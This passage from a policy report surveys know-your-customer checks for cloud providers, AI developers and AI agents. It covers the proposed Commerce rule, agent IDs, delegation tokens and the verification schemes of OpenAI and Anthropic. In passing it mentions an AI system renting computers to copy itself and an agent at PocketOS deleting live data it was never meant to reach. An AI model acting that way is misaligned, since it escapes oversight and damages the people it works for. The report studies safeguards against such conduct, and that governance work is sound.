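Competitors who share customer information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It could catch a developer who used the same name twice, but probably not one who set up a new shell company for each account.

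One hope was that the new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help with shell companies. The government has since given up most of it.

#### What the government would learn

Under the scheme, a cloud company would identify a large customer, its directors and senior managers, and its beneficial owners. It would ask the customer in general terms what the computing power was for, and watch for a pattern of use that didn't match the answer.

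The company would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile written by the government. Possible signs include:

- a place on the Entity List or a sanctions list
- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners, board members or large data transfers
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more computing power than the leading models normally need

An honest developer might show the last of these signs, but reporting it would still be useful because the government would learn that someone was about to try to build an unusually large model.

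Written profiles would spare cloud companies some of the subjective decisions banks must make about suspicious activity. Customers who knew the profiles could try to avoid matching them, though a request for tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide.

#### Keeping customers' work private

A cloud company could apply the threshold without reading a customer's code or data, using the chip types and hours it already records for billing. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see that code or data.

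However, the company cannot easily check what the customer has told it. Training a model and running a finished one can both take a great deal of computing power. The number of chips and how they are connected give some indication of which the customer is doing, and Egan and Heim planned to study whether patterns in network traffic could give more. None of this would show whether a customer was training a model for medical research or for hacking.

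#### The cloud company as a checkpoint

Egan and Heim thought that cloud companies could eventually help enforce other rules. If the government made safety or security standards compulsory for developers, a cloud company could ask for proof of compliance before renting out chips. The regulator would then work through a few large companies, which could quickly cut off a customer's access.

The same arrangement could apply to AI agents, with the developer asking for proof that a deployer's agent meets some standard. This would work only if such a standard existed. A cloud company can easily confirm that a customer holds a certificate, but it is badly placed to judge whether a model is safe.

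A footnote in the paper considers an AI system that tries to rent computers by itself, perhaps to copy itself. Cloud companies that dealt only with verified legal entities would have grounds to refuse it. The rest of the paper covers how models are developed and sets aside most questions about their use afterwards.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added two tasks to those in Trump's order. American cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreigner used their computers to train certain large models, and make their foreign resellers verify customers.

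The Commerce Department combined both orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. The proposal required a basic identity check for every foreign customer, however small, and an extra report for large training runs. Egan and Heim had suggested a similar system, with light checks for everyone and thorough checks for the largest users, but the Commerce Department left out most of the thorough checks.

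#### Who counts as a provider

The rule covered any American person or company, including resellers, that offered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing equipment on which customers could install and run software they chose. It included free trials and machines rented whole to a single customer. The department also meant to include proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for their users and can hide where it came from. The rule excluded companies that only register domain names.

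The proposed rule covered an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resold its parent's servers would presumably still have counted as a foreign reseller.

#### Opening an account

Suppose a game studio in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. Under the provider's customer identification program, which resembles the one banks must have, the provider would collect:

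- the studio's name, its address, the country under whose laws it exists, and the places from which it will use the servers
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit

Banks must obtain an identification number, but cloud providers would not have had to, because the department thought that verifying national identity numbers would be too burdensome. The login records are more useful at a cloud provider than they would be at a bank, because investigators could compare them with the records of an attack.

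The provider would then verify the identities of the studio and its foreign beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods such as database checks, or both, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it.

If the provider could not verify someone, its written program would have to state when it would refuse the account, restrict it, monitor it more closely or close it. The program would also have to offer a remedy to honest customers who failed the check. Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The department estimated that the whole process would take an employee 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic for checking a company with several foreign owners.

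After that, the customer would have to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck its information periodically, though the rule set no fixed interval. The rule also did not generally require the provider to ask what the servers were for, so the provider would have no stated purpose to compare with later activity.

#### Resellers abroad

If the studio instead rented the same servers from a reseller in Portugal, the American provider would have to make sure that the reseller had and followed its own written identification program. If the Commerce Department asked for a copy of the program, the provider would have ten days to supply it.

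If a provider found evidence that a reseller was neglecting its checks or making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

These duties would have gone further than an American bank's duties towards a foreign bank. The bank must examine the foreign bank and its controls, but the cloud provider would have had to require the reseller to carry out minimum checks. An AI developer could put the same requirement into its contracts with the resellers of its models. It would have to be willing to lose a large reseller that refused, as the proposed rule would have forced cloud providers to do.

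#### Yearly certificates

Each provider would file a certificate with the Commerce Department every year, plus one for each foreign reseller. The first certificate would describe how the provider verified customers, detected hacking and identified large training runs. The provider would also list its foreign resellers and explain how it would handle any foreign customers it had not yet verified. In later years, the provider would confirm that it had updated its program and kept count of failed verifications.

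The department could have inspected a provider's program, recommended changes or requested an audit. This would have given it some idea of how the system was working, which is more than the public knows about AI developers' checks on deployers. But providers would have had to describe only their monitoring tools in the certificate, not how much of their business those tools covered. Under that requirement, TD Bank could have described its monitoring software accurately while leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

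The proposal had no close equivalent to a bank's suspicious activity report for ordinary accounts. It used the term "red flags" for signs of possible hacking, and the department asked the public whether providers should have to report them to the government.

#### Foreign training runs

A provider would have to report a foreign customer if it knew that doing business with that customer resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with hacking. "Knew" had the same broad meaning as in export law.

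The provider would have 15 days to report. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell the provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would identify the customer and give the expected dates of the training run, the estimated number of calculations and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft and disclose relevant security breaches from the past four years.

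The proposal gave examples to show how far this went:

- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing power. It must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.
- An American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer, then changes the method partway through. It must report once it has reason to believe that the model will be powerful enough to count.

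The second example is more useful for AI agents. The duty to report would begin when the facts changed, even if no report was required when the two companies signed the contract. A similar rule could require deployers to tell an agent's developer when they give the agent a new power, such as making payments.

The proposal did not say exactly which models were large enough. The department planned to set the technical conditions later, in separate notices it could update as AI advanced. That would have helped the rule keep up, but it meant companies had to comment on a duty without knowing how many customers it would affect. The report was only a notification, so a foreign customer would not have needed the government's approval to start training.

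#### Special measures

The Commerce Department could also have imposed "special measures", which were orders for providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. One kind would have applied to customers in a foreign country where a significant number of people used American cloud services for hacking or resold them to hackers. The other would have applied to particular foreign people or companies with a record of either.

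Before acting, the department would consult other agencies and consider the harm to American providers and to honest customers. An order would last up to a year unless the department extended it.

The proposal was unclear about how soon providers would have to comply. Its introduction mentioned a delay of 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule gave them at least 180 days. Either delay would be far too long to stop a hacker who can change servers in an afternoon. Special measures could work better against a reseller, which has a business to protect and cannot disappear as easily.

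#### An exemption for companies that look for abuse

Providers could request an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. The program would list red flags, including suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and warnings from victims. The provider would have to watch for these and respond, for instance by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Senior managers would oversee the program, and the provider would update it as hackers changed their methods.

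The department would also consider whether the provider helped investigators voluntarily, and whether it joined other companies in sharing data on abuse in ways that protected privacy. An exempt provider would still have to report foreign training runs, and the department could withdraw the exemption at any time.

The exemption was perhaps the most promising part of the proposal as a model for AI agents. Developers already monitor how customers use their models, and monitoring can catch a harmful customer whose documents are in order. But the exemption treated monitoring as a substitute for knowing the customer, while banks must do both.

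### Costs and objections

The department estimated the rule's annualised cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies resold cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 affected providers and the high one on 1,837, a count that includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

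Spread evenly, that comes to about $11,000 a year per company at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Even the department's high total is less than half a percent of that, though banks do much more monitoring. The department's estimate left out what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs and gave no dollar figure for the benefits.

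The proposal responds to the comments of 2021, which people had written before the AI provisions existed:

| Comment in 2021 | What the department did in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Skilled hackers will get around identity checks | Kept the checks, with freedom for providers to design their own methods |
| Compliance will be expensive | Let providers adjust their programs to their size and risks |
| The rule should not reach foreign subsidiaries | Left them out |
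| Collecting the data may conflict with European or Californian privacy law | Argued that the data was unprotected or that exceptions applied |
| Restrictions will drive customers to foreign cloud companies | Promised to weigh competitive harm before imposing special measures |
| Exemptions will defeat the purpose | Kept them, for providers with approved programs against abuse |

The first objection is the most serious, and the department didn't really answer it. A hacker can use a stolen identity, pay someone else to open an account, or break into an honest customer's account. Findley and colleagues' experiments also suggest that some resellers would accept weak documents, whatever their written programs required.

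The checks might still be useful even if they didn't stop the best hackers. Less skilled ones would make mistakes, and every false account would take some effort to set up. Payment details and login times could also help investigators after an attack, and helping them was one of the main purposes of the 2021 order. This is more a reason to keep good records than to expect the checks to keep criminals out.

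The department invited comments on the full proposal until April 29, 2024. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American cloud services, but said the department's solutions had several deficiencies and would be ineffective. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, which is when agencies usually answer such comments.

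### What the proposal left out

The identity checks would have applied only to foreign customers. An account would have been exempt if the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", a term that included American citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A hacker in Ohio would not have needed verification as a foreign customer, although providers would have had to take reasonable care to check customers' claims to be US persons.

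That limit made some sense for an order about foreign hacking, but it would make little sense for AI agents, since an American company's agent can delete a database or send fraudulent emails as easily as a foreign company's.

The proposal also did not clearly cover access to models. A customer who rents a server can install almost anything on it, whereas one who uses a model through an API normally sends requests to software that someone else chose and installed. An ordinary model API would therefore probably have been outside the definition of infrastructure as a service, even if the same company also rented out servers.

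Some businesses that run agents would have come under the rule as cloud customers. If a Brazilian retailer rented American servers for a customer service agent, the provider would have had to verify the retailer's identity, but not to ask which model the agent used, which tools it had, or whether it could issue refunds without approval. The reports on AI would not have included these details either, because they covered the training of large models and not how people used them afterwards.

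### After the AI order was revoked

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, was not revoked. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), which continued the emergency over foreign hacking in March 2026, lists the order among the steps taken under that emergency and mentions only Biden's AI order as revoked. The Commerce Department therefore still has its original instructions on identity checks and special measures. It might also be able to keep some duties for resellers, because the 2021 order refers to people who rent from another customer.

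The proposed rule seems to be dormant. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no clear sign that the department has since completed or formally withdrawn it. The department could still return to the identity checks, but it would have to remove the parts that relied on Biden's order or find new authority for them. The proposal imposes no duties on cloud companies until the department issues a final rule.

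In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation, and would not enforce it in the meantime. An article in the National Law Review concluded that without the rule, no American export control would restrict renting computing power as such. That was close to the bureau's position in 2009, although its January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China require exporters to prevent unauthorised remote use.

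## 2023 to 2026: proposals to check the businesses that build AI agents

Egan and Heim designed their 2023 scheme for very large customers, few enough for a cloud company to interview. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that know-your-customer (KYC) checks on deployers at the API would instead have to handle a very large number of small requests, many of them generated automatically by software.

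Ansari still thinks governments should pay more attention to how people use models, because a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once somebody gives it tools and a memory. Rules based on training don't account for this. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that threshold excludes the computing power used to run the model afterwards.

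Researchers and industry writers have proposed several kinds of check for this later stage:

| Proposal | Who checks whom | What they collect | What triggers a closer look | Closest older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | Developers check API customers | Identity and intended use | Dangerous capabilities, high-risk countries, heavy use | Banks |
| Wider safety frameworks | Developers or regulators check deployers | Records and tests of changes to a model | A change that the developer's safety work did not cover | Certification of modified aircraft |
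| Agent identifiers | Online services check agents | Who runs the agent, its tools, past incidents | Large payments, contact with people | Aircraft tail numbers |
| Authenticated delegation | Online services check an agent's permissions | Signed proof of who allowed what | A request beyond the permission | App logins |
| Know your agent | Banks and shops check agents | Owner, permissions, behaviour | Unusual activity | Banks |

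### Bank-style checks by the developer

Under the proposal closest to banking, a deployer would apply for access to a model much as a company opens a bank account. As BlueDot Impact describes the process, the developer would verify the deployer's identity, ask what it will use the model for, and request evidence that it handles risky capabilities responsibly. The developer would then decide what counts as suspicious for that deployer, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement.

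The more detailed proposals apply to models with dangerous skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a developer first write down which uses justify access to such a model, then check each user's identity and trustworthiness. Customers with ties to high-risk countries would get the enhanced due diligence that banks use. The developer would also penalise customers who let an unauthorised person use their account, a method some scammers use to get past banks' checks.

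*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to AI that can find security flaws. A company that defends computer systems would apply for access, go through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and then log in with a physical security key. For the riskiest models, the company might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled building. An independent body could run the checks instead of the developer, partly because some applicants may compete with the developer.

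Heavy use could also trigger a check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework that includes KYC screening for "users with high output needs". This is similar to Egan and Heim's threshold for computing power and has the same weakness for agents, which can do a lot of damage with little use.

Privacy is a harder problem for AI developers than it was for cloud companies, which could apply a threshold using their own billing records. To find misuse of a model, a developer may have to examine what people ask it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests automated monitoring of a targeted subset of cloud users, with technical methods to protect their privacy, but doubts that this would be legally and commercially viable on the scale required. The alternative is to look only for unusual amounts of computing, which might reveal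 someone using AI to search for software flaws on a large scale, unless honest customers come to use just as much.

BlueDot Impact suggests that the checks could be temporary, which would partly address the worry about burdens on users. Developers could make a capability generally available once society has adapted to it.

Deployers may also lie. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, including account identification and request logs. But Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable, state-backed deployer, a high standard that banks would probably also fail to meet.

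### Extending safety frameworks to deployers

At least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask how safety rules could also cover businesses that modify a developer's model. Some fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. Others add scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Their analysis excludes businesses that use a model without modifying it.

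One option is to regulate deployers directly, which might mean requiring them to register, record what they changed, test the result, and report incidents to the developer or the authorities. Williams and colleagues suggest letting deployers use the developer's safety case so that they don't all have to repeat the developer's work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The deployer would have to keep its version within the limits of that argument. For example, if the safety case assumed that a person approves every payment, a deployer that removed the approval step would need to do more safety work.

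The obvious objection is that there are very many deployers, many of them small. Compliance costs could drive some out of business, while others would ignore the rules and hope not to be caught. A deployer may also know too little about the underlying model to test it properly, and there may not be enough experts to write good safety cases for everyone. Williams and colleagues reply that governments could limit the duties to some deployers, based for instance on company size, the computing power used for the modification, or whether the original safety case still holds. They admit that any limit would miss some risks.

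The other option is to make developers responsible. A developer would vet deployers before letting them modify a model, monitor what they do, and prohibit the riskiest changes. It would also leave a margin in its safety tests for the improvements deployers are likely to make. Williams and colleagues suggest refusing deployers that have broken the rules with an earlier model, but note that this would require a central register.

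This would give a regulator far fewer companies to supervise. But developers cannot foresee every modification, and they might protect themselves by banning useful ones or by storing everyone's conversations. A regulator with powers only over developers could not act directly against a dangerous deployer. Most of these controls would also be impractical for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance. They say any regulation of developers should require them to consider modifications, and that deployers should have duties only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That caution seems reasonable, since they found that verified examples of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025. Their approach may suit agents less well, because a review of changes to the model could have missed what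 went wrong at PocketOS.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the same gap from the perspective of safety engineering. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on a particular road layout, whereas AI developers mostly study the model apart from any one use. McDermid and colleagues think each group could borrow from the other. For example, AI developers could look for common mode failures, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. This might happen if a developer and a deployer relied on the same model to filter harmful requests.

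### Giving each agent an identifier

The checks so far are mainly between the developer and the deployer. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has led three papers on how everyone else could identify the agent they are dealing with.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed that companies running agents attach identifiers to them, monitor them in real time, and keep logs. An identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. Monitoring software might flag a very large payment or an agent that had started many others. It might then pause the activity until the user confirmed it, much as banks do when they suspect fraud.

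The second paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), describes what an identifier would contain. Each identifier would belong to an instance, roughly one session of an AI system with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier would combine a unique string of characters with other information, such as past incidents and links to any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

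An ID is only useful if it is hard to fake, so the company that issues it would add a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if somebody has altered the ID. An attacker could still copy a genuine ID onto another agent, so the company would also have to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends.

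Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several other agents to make scam telephone calls. The telephone company records each agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that run the agents and follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. The police could instead trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also use agents without IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect their calls.

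Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, rather than IDs everywhere. They say that services should still admit agents without IDs. They mostly leave for later how IDs would work when one business builds on a system that another runs, which is a deployer's usual position.

The third paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds certificates, in which an auditor or someone else vouches for facts about an agent. These can cover which tools the agent can use, how independently it may act, and whether it deletes sensitive information. An accurate certificate might have alerted PocketOS to what its agent could reach, but it would have gone out of date as soon as somebody added a tool.

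Certificates have failed before. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. They suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they work.

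IDs could also give a few companies too much power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies, even ones that spied on them. In the 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services. A non-profit could issue identifiers free and automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with website security certificates.

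Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether agents should have to register. *How to Count AIs* proposes a law requiring any agent that takes economically significant actions to carry the credentials of a registered entity, called an A-corp. Businesses would have to verify those credentials, much as banks verify customers. The business would not normally learn which person was behind the agent, but investigators could find out. The paper recommends a legal duty rather than training models to identify themselves, because not every developer would do the training and users can remove it.

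*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to an account without universal registration. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the suspect agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its traffic for the canary and finds the account. In the paper's tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly on agents that were not trying to evade them. A second kind hides the signal in the meaning of the text, so paraphrasing does not remove it. The method makes the supplier's customer records more important, because finding the account does little good if its owner used a false name. It also requires a supplier with traffic to search, so it would not find someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

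### Signed permission to act

An ID can tell a shop who is behind an agent, but the shop may not know whether that person allowed a particular purchase. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove that permission. Their proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar.

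Suppose a traveller wants an agent to buy a flight for no more than $500:

1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token saying who the traveller is.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the same provider, or the company that runs the agent does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities.
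3. The traveller signs a delegation token, which says that this agent may buy one flight for up to $500 before Friday. The token contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can use it with a different agent.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the booking site, which checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the expiry date. The site can then sell the agent a $450 ticket but refuse to sell it an $800 one.

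The booking site enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or a malicious web page tricks it. If the PocketOS agent had carried a token that covered only the testing environment, Railway could have refused to delete the live data. This depends on the service checking the limit, and South and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable service would be a critical weakness.

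Most people cannot write formal permissions, so South and colleagues would have them describe an agent's limits in ordinary language. An AI model would translate this into precise rules for the user to approve. The model may translate wrongly, and the user may not notice. People also start to approve requests without reading them when they see too many. South and colleagues therefore prefer simple rules about which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, with extra approval only for rare or sensitive actions.

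The identity provider could also learn a lot about a person by tracking which websites their agents visit. One remedy is to use a different pseudonym at each website. Another is to let users hold signed credentials themselves and show only the necessary part, though less software supports this.

Deployers need permissions that can pass along a chain of agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, bars anyone from passing on more permission than they have. If a retailer allows an agent to make refunds of up to $100, that agent cannot authorise a second agent to refund $200. The service at the end of the chain must check every link. This is a little like the travel rule for bank payments, but the tokens also carry limits on what the agent may do.

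Ordinary software does not yet work this way. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Businesses that use it unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent pose as the user or give it a permanent key with too much access. Newer methods partly fix this. One lets the user approve a request later on another device, and another keeps the keys in a vault so that the agent never handles them. But no widely used token can yet prove a whole chain of permissions.

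### "Know your agent" at banks and shops

Some writers in banking and commerce want businesses to check the agents that come to them as customers. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Gorelov describes a customer who tells an AI assistant to check her account daily and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Each transfer is harmless, but constant automatic transfers could confuse bank software designed to spot unusual behaviour by people.

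Gorelov's proposal is modelled on bank KYC. The bank would establish who owns an agent and where it came from, assess its risks, and keep monitoring it. It would also need to know what the customer had authorised the agent to do. Gorelov warns that a bank may not currently be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes, which could leave the customer unprotected.

Unlike the model's developer, a bank that checks an agent has already verified the account holder and knows the amount and destination of each payment. It can also block a payment, whether the agent runs on Claude, GPT or an open-weight model on a laptop. But the bank sees only what the agent does at that bank. The developer might notice that the same agent was writing fraudulent emails an hour earlier, or that 50 agents at 50 different banks were working for one customer.

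An agent can also avoid the check by pretending to be a person. *Why We Need 'Know Your Agent' Standards Now* (Tome, 2026) complains that businesses mostly rely on agents to identify themselves, which a dishonest operator's agent need not do. Tests for telling people from software are also unreliable, and will probably become less reliable as agents improve. A bank could instead ask for proof of a human identity before any large payment, but honest customers would then have to interrupt their agents to provide it.

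### Work on common standards

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how identity standards and access controls should apply to agents. Tome summarises its approach as treating an agent like any other user of a company's computer systems, whom the company must identify and whose access it must manage. Tome finds five elements in it:

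- identities that others can verify
- managed credentials
- no more access than the job requires
- audit trails that nobody can secretly alter
- safeguards against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent

The rule on minimum access would have helped PocketOS most. But the concept paper is an early step towards guidance and does not oblige any company to follow it. It also covers how a company should manage agents, not how a developer should check its customers.

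The technology is further along inside individual companies than between them. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of May 2026 and found that two of them offered ways to authenticate an agent's tool calls within their own systems. Externally verifiable proof was not yet in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agent infrastructure is less mature at detecting and remedying harm.

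### Which duties already exist

Banks must still identify customers who use AI agents. Gorelov thinks anti-money-laundering and sanctions law might also require banks to link each agent to a verified customer, but this is not a settled rule.

Some businesses have imposed duties by contract. Since March 4, 2026, Amazon has required AI agents used by its sellers and by outside software developers to identify themselves as automated systems at all times and to stop using its services when Amazon tells them to. Amazon can enforce these requirements against companies that have agreed to its terms, but it has no such contract with the operators of other agents.

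The EU's AI Act is the main enacted law in this area. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, though not which one or who runs it. Developers of general-purpose models must also give the businesses that build on them information about the models and help those businesses comply with the Act. A business that modifies a model heavily enough could take on a developer's duties, but Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected this to happen to very few. The Act therefore mainly requires developers to inform the businesses that build on their models, whereas a customer check would also need those businesses to tell developers what their agents can do.

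## 2025 and 2026: identity checks adopted by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic already check some of their customers. They have done more of this since 2025, mostly by choice, although a US government order in June 2026 required Anthropic to screen users by nationality. Neither company questions every deployer closely. Their checks resemble parts of the older systems:

| Older check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
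|---|---|---|
| Identification | Personal ID, business records or both, for certain models and features | Personal ID, plus company details for organisations, in some cases |
| Ownership test | Not on its published list of requirements | Bars companies with majority owners in unsupported regions |
| Declared end use | Cybersecurity customers describe their work and must keep to it | Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards for work such as security research |
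| Enhanced due diligence | Separate approval for the most capable cybersecurity models | Extra verification for the same kinds of sensitive work |
| Continued monitoring | Automated monitoring, with suspensions | Automated monitoring, with suspensions |

### Proof of identity

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations using its API in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that somebody at the organisation had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step", partly because criminals can take over accounts that others opened honestly.

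A passport identifies the person applying but is little help in judging the company. OpenAI now has a business check as well. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a company should be ready to give its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and information about its activities or intended use. The person applying may also have to prove they are authorized to act for the company. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and screen the company for risk. Some products require the business check, some the identity check, and some both. A customer that fails can keep using whatever it already had access to.

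OpenAI's list is close to what an American bank collects from a company, except that it does not include beneficial owners. A software company with three shareholders might pass the check without naming any of them.

Anthropic began its own checks in 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a customer must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records, for instance to review an appeal, and promises not to train its models on them.

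Anthropic asks customers to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester points out that Anthropic has not specified the use cases. This may make it harder for fraudsters to prepare, but it also means outsiders can't tell which deployers Anthropic has checked. Forrester expects some users to respond by switching to a developer that doesn't ask for ID or by running a model themselves.

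### Companies with owners in unsupported countries

Anthropic does not sell Claude in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries had kept their access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, bars any organisation whose owners place it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such regions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first such restriction by an American AI company.

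Anthropic bars every company with majority owners in an unsupported region, so a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Singapore cannot use Claude to answer customers' questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's affiliates rule, now suspended, came less than four weeks after Anthropic's bar and covered only companies whose owners were on a government list.

Anthropic's reason is that a government such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or work with its intelligence services, even if their leaders don't want to. The concern is real, but the result is much like de-risking at banks, where honest customers lose access because of the group they belong to.

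It is also unclear how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer. The announcement sets out a rule but no procedure, and the company details listed on Anthropic's verification page do not include owners. Anthropic could use the registration number to look up a company's owners, if the register lists them. A customer that the rule excludes may keep its access if it conceals its ownership.

### OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work

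OpenAI's most detailed checks are for cybersecurity. Its ordinary models block many cybersecurity requests because someone who finds a flaw could fix it or exploit it. In February 2026 the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse verified defenders less often. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the program began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves.

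The program is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported the addition of two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. As OpenAI describes them, access now works in steps:

- **Standard:** customers without approval get the usual safeguards.
- **Daybreak Blue:** approved individuals and organisations get fewer refusals on some models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents.
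- **Daybreak Red:** approved organisations can use more capable models for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individuals cannot apply.
- **GPT-6 Cyber:** an organisation with Red access needs another approval to use this specialised model.

Banks also ask riskier customers more questions, but they have to guess the risk from facts such as a customer's country or line of business. OpenAI's tiers depend more on what the customer wants to be able to do. That seems a better starting point for AI agents, because the developer knows which model and which safeguards a customer has requested.

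#### What the customer declares

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills, their planned work, and the account they will use. Individuals go through a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Under the terms OpenAI used in August 2026, a business customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any material change in writing. It may use the program only for approved purposes and only through its own staff. It may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. A false answer or an unreported change is a serious breach of contract. If a breach leads to a claim by a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

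An exporter gets similar promises in an end-user statement, usually once, before it ships the goods. OpenAI's customer must keep its answers up to date, so a company that moved from defending its own network to testing other people's would have to tell OpenAI. But this duty covers only the information on the application form. If the company said it would use an agent to respond to incidents, and the agent later gained access to another database, the company's answer might still be true, so it might not have to report the change.

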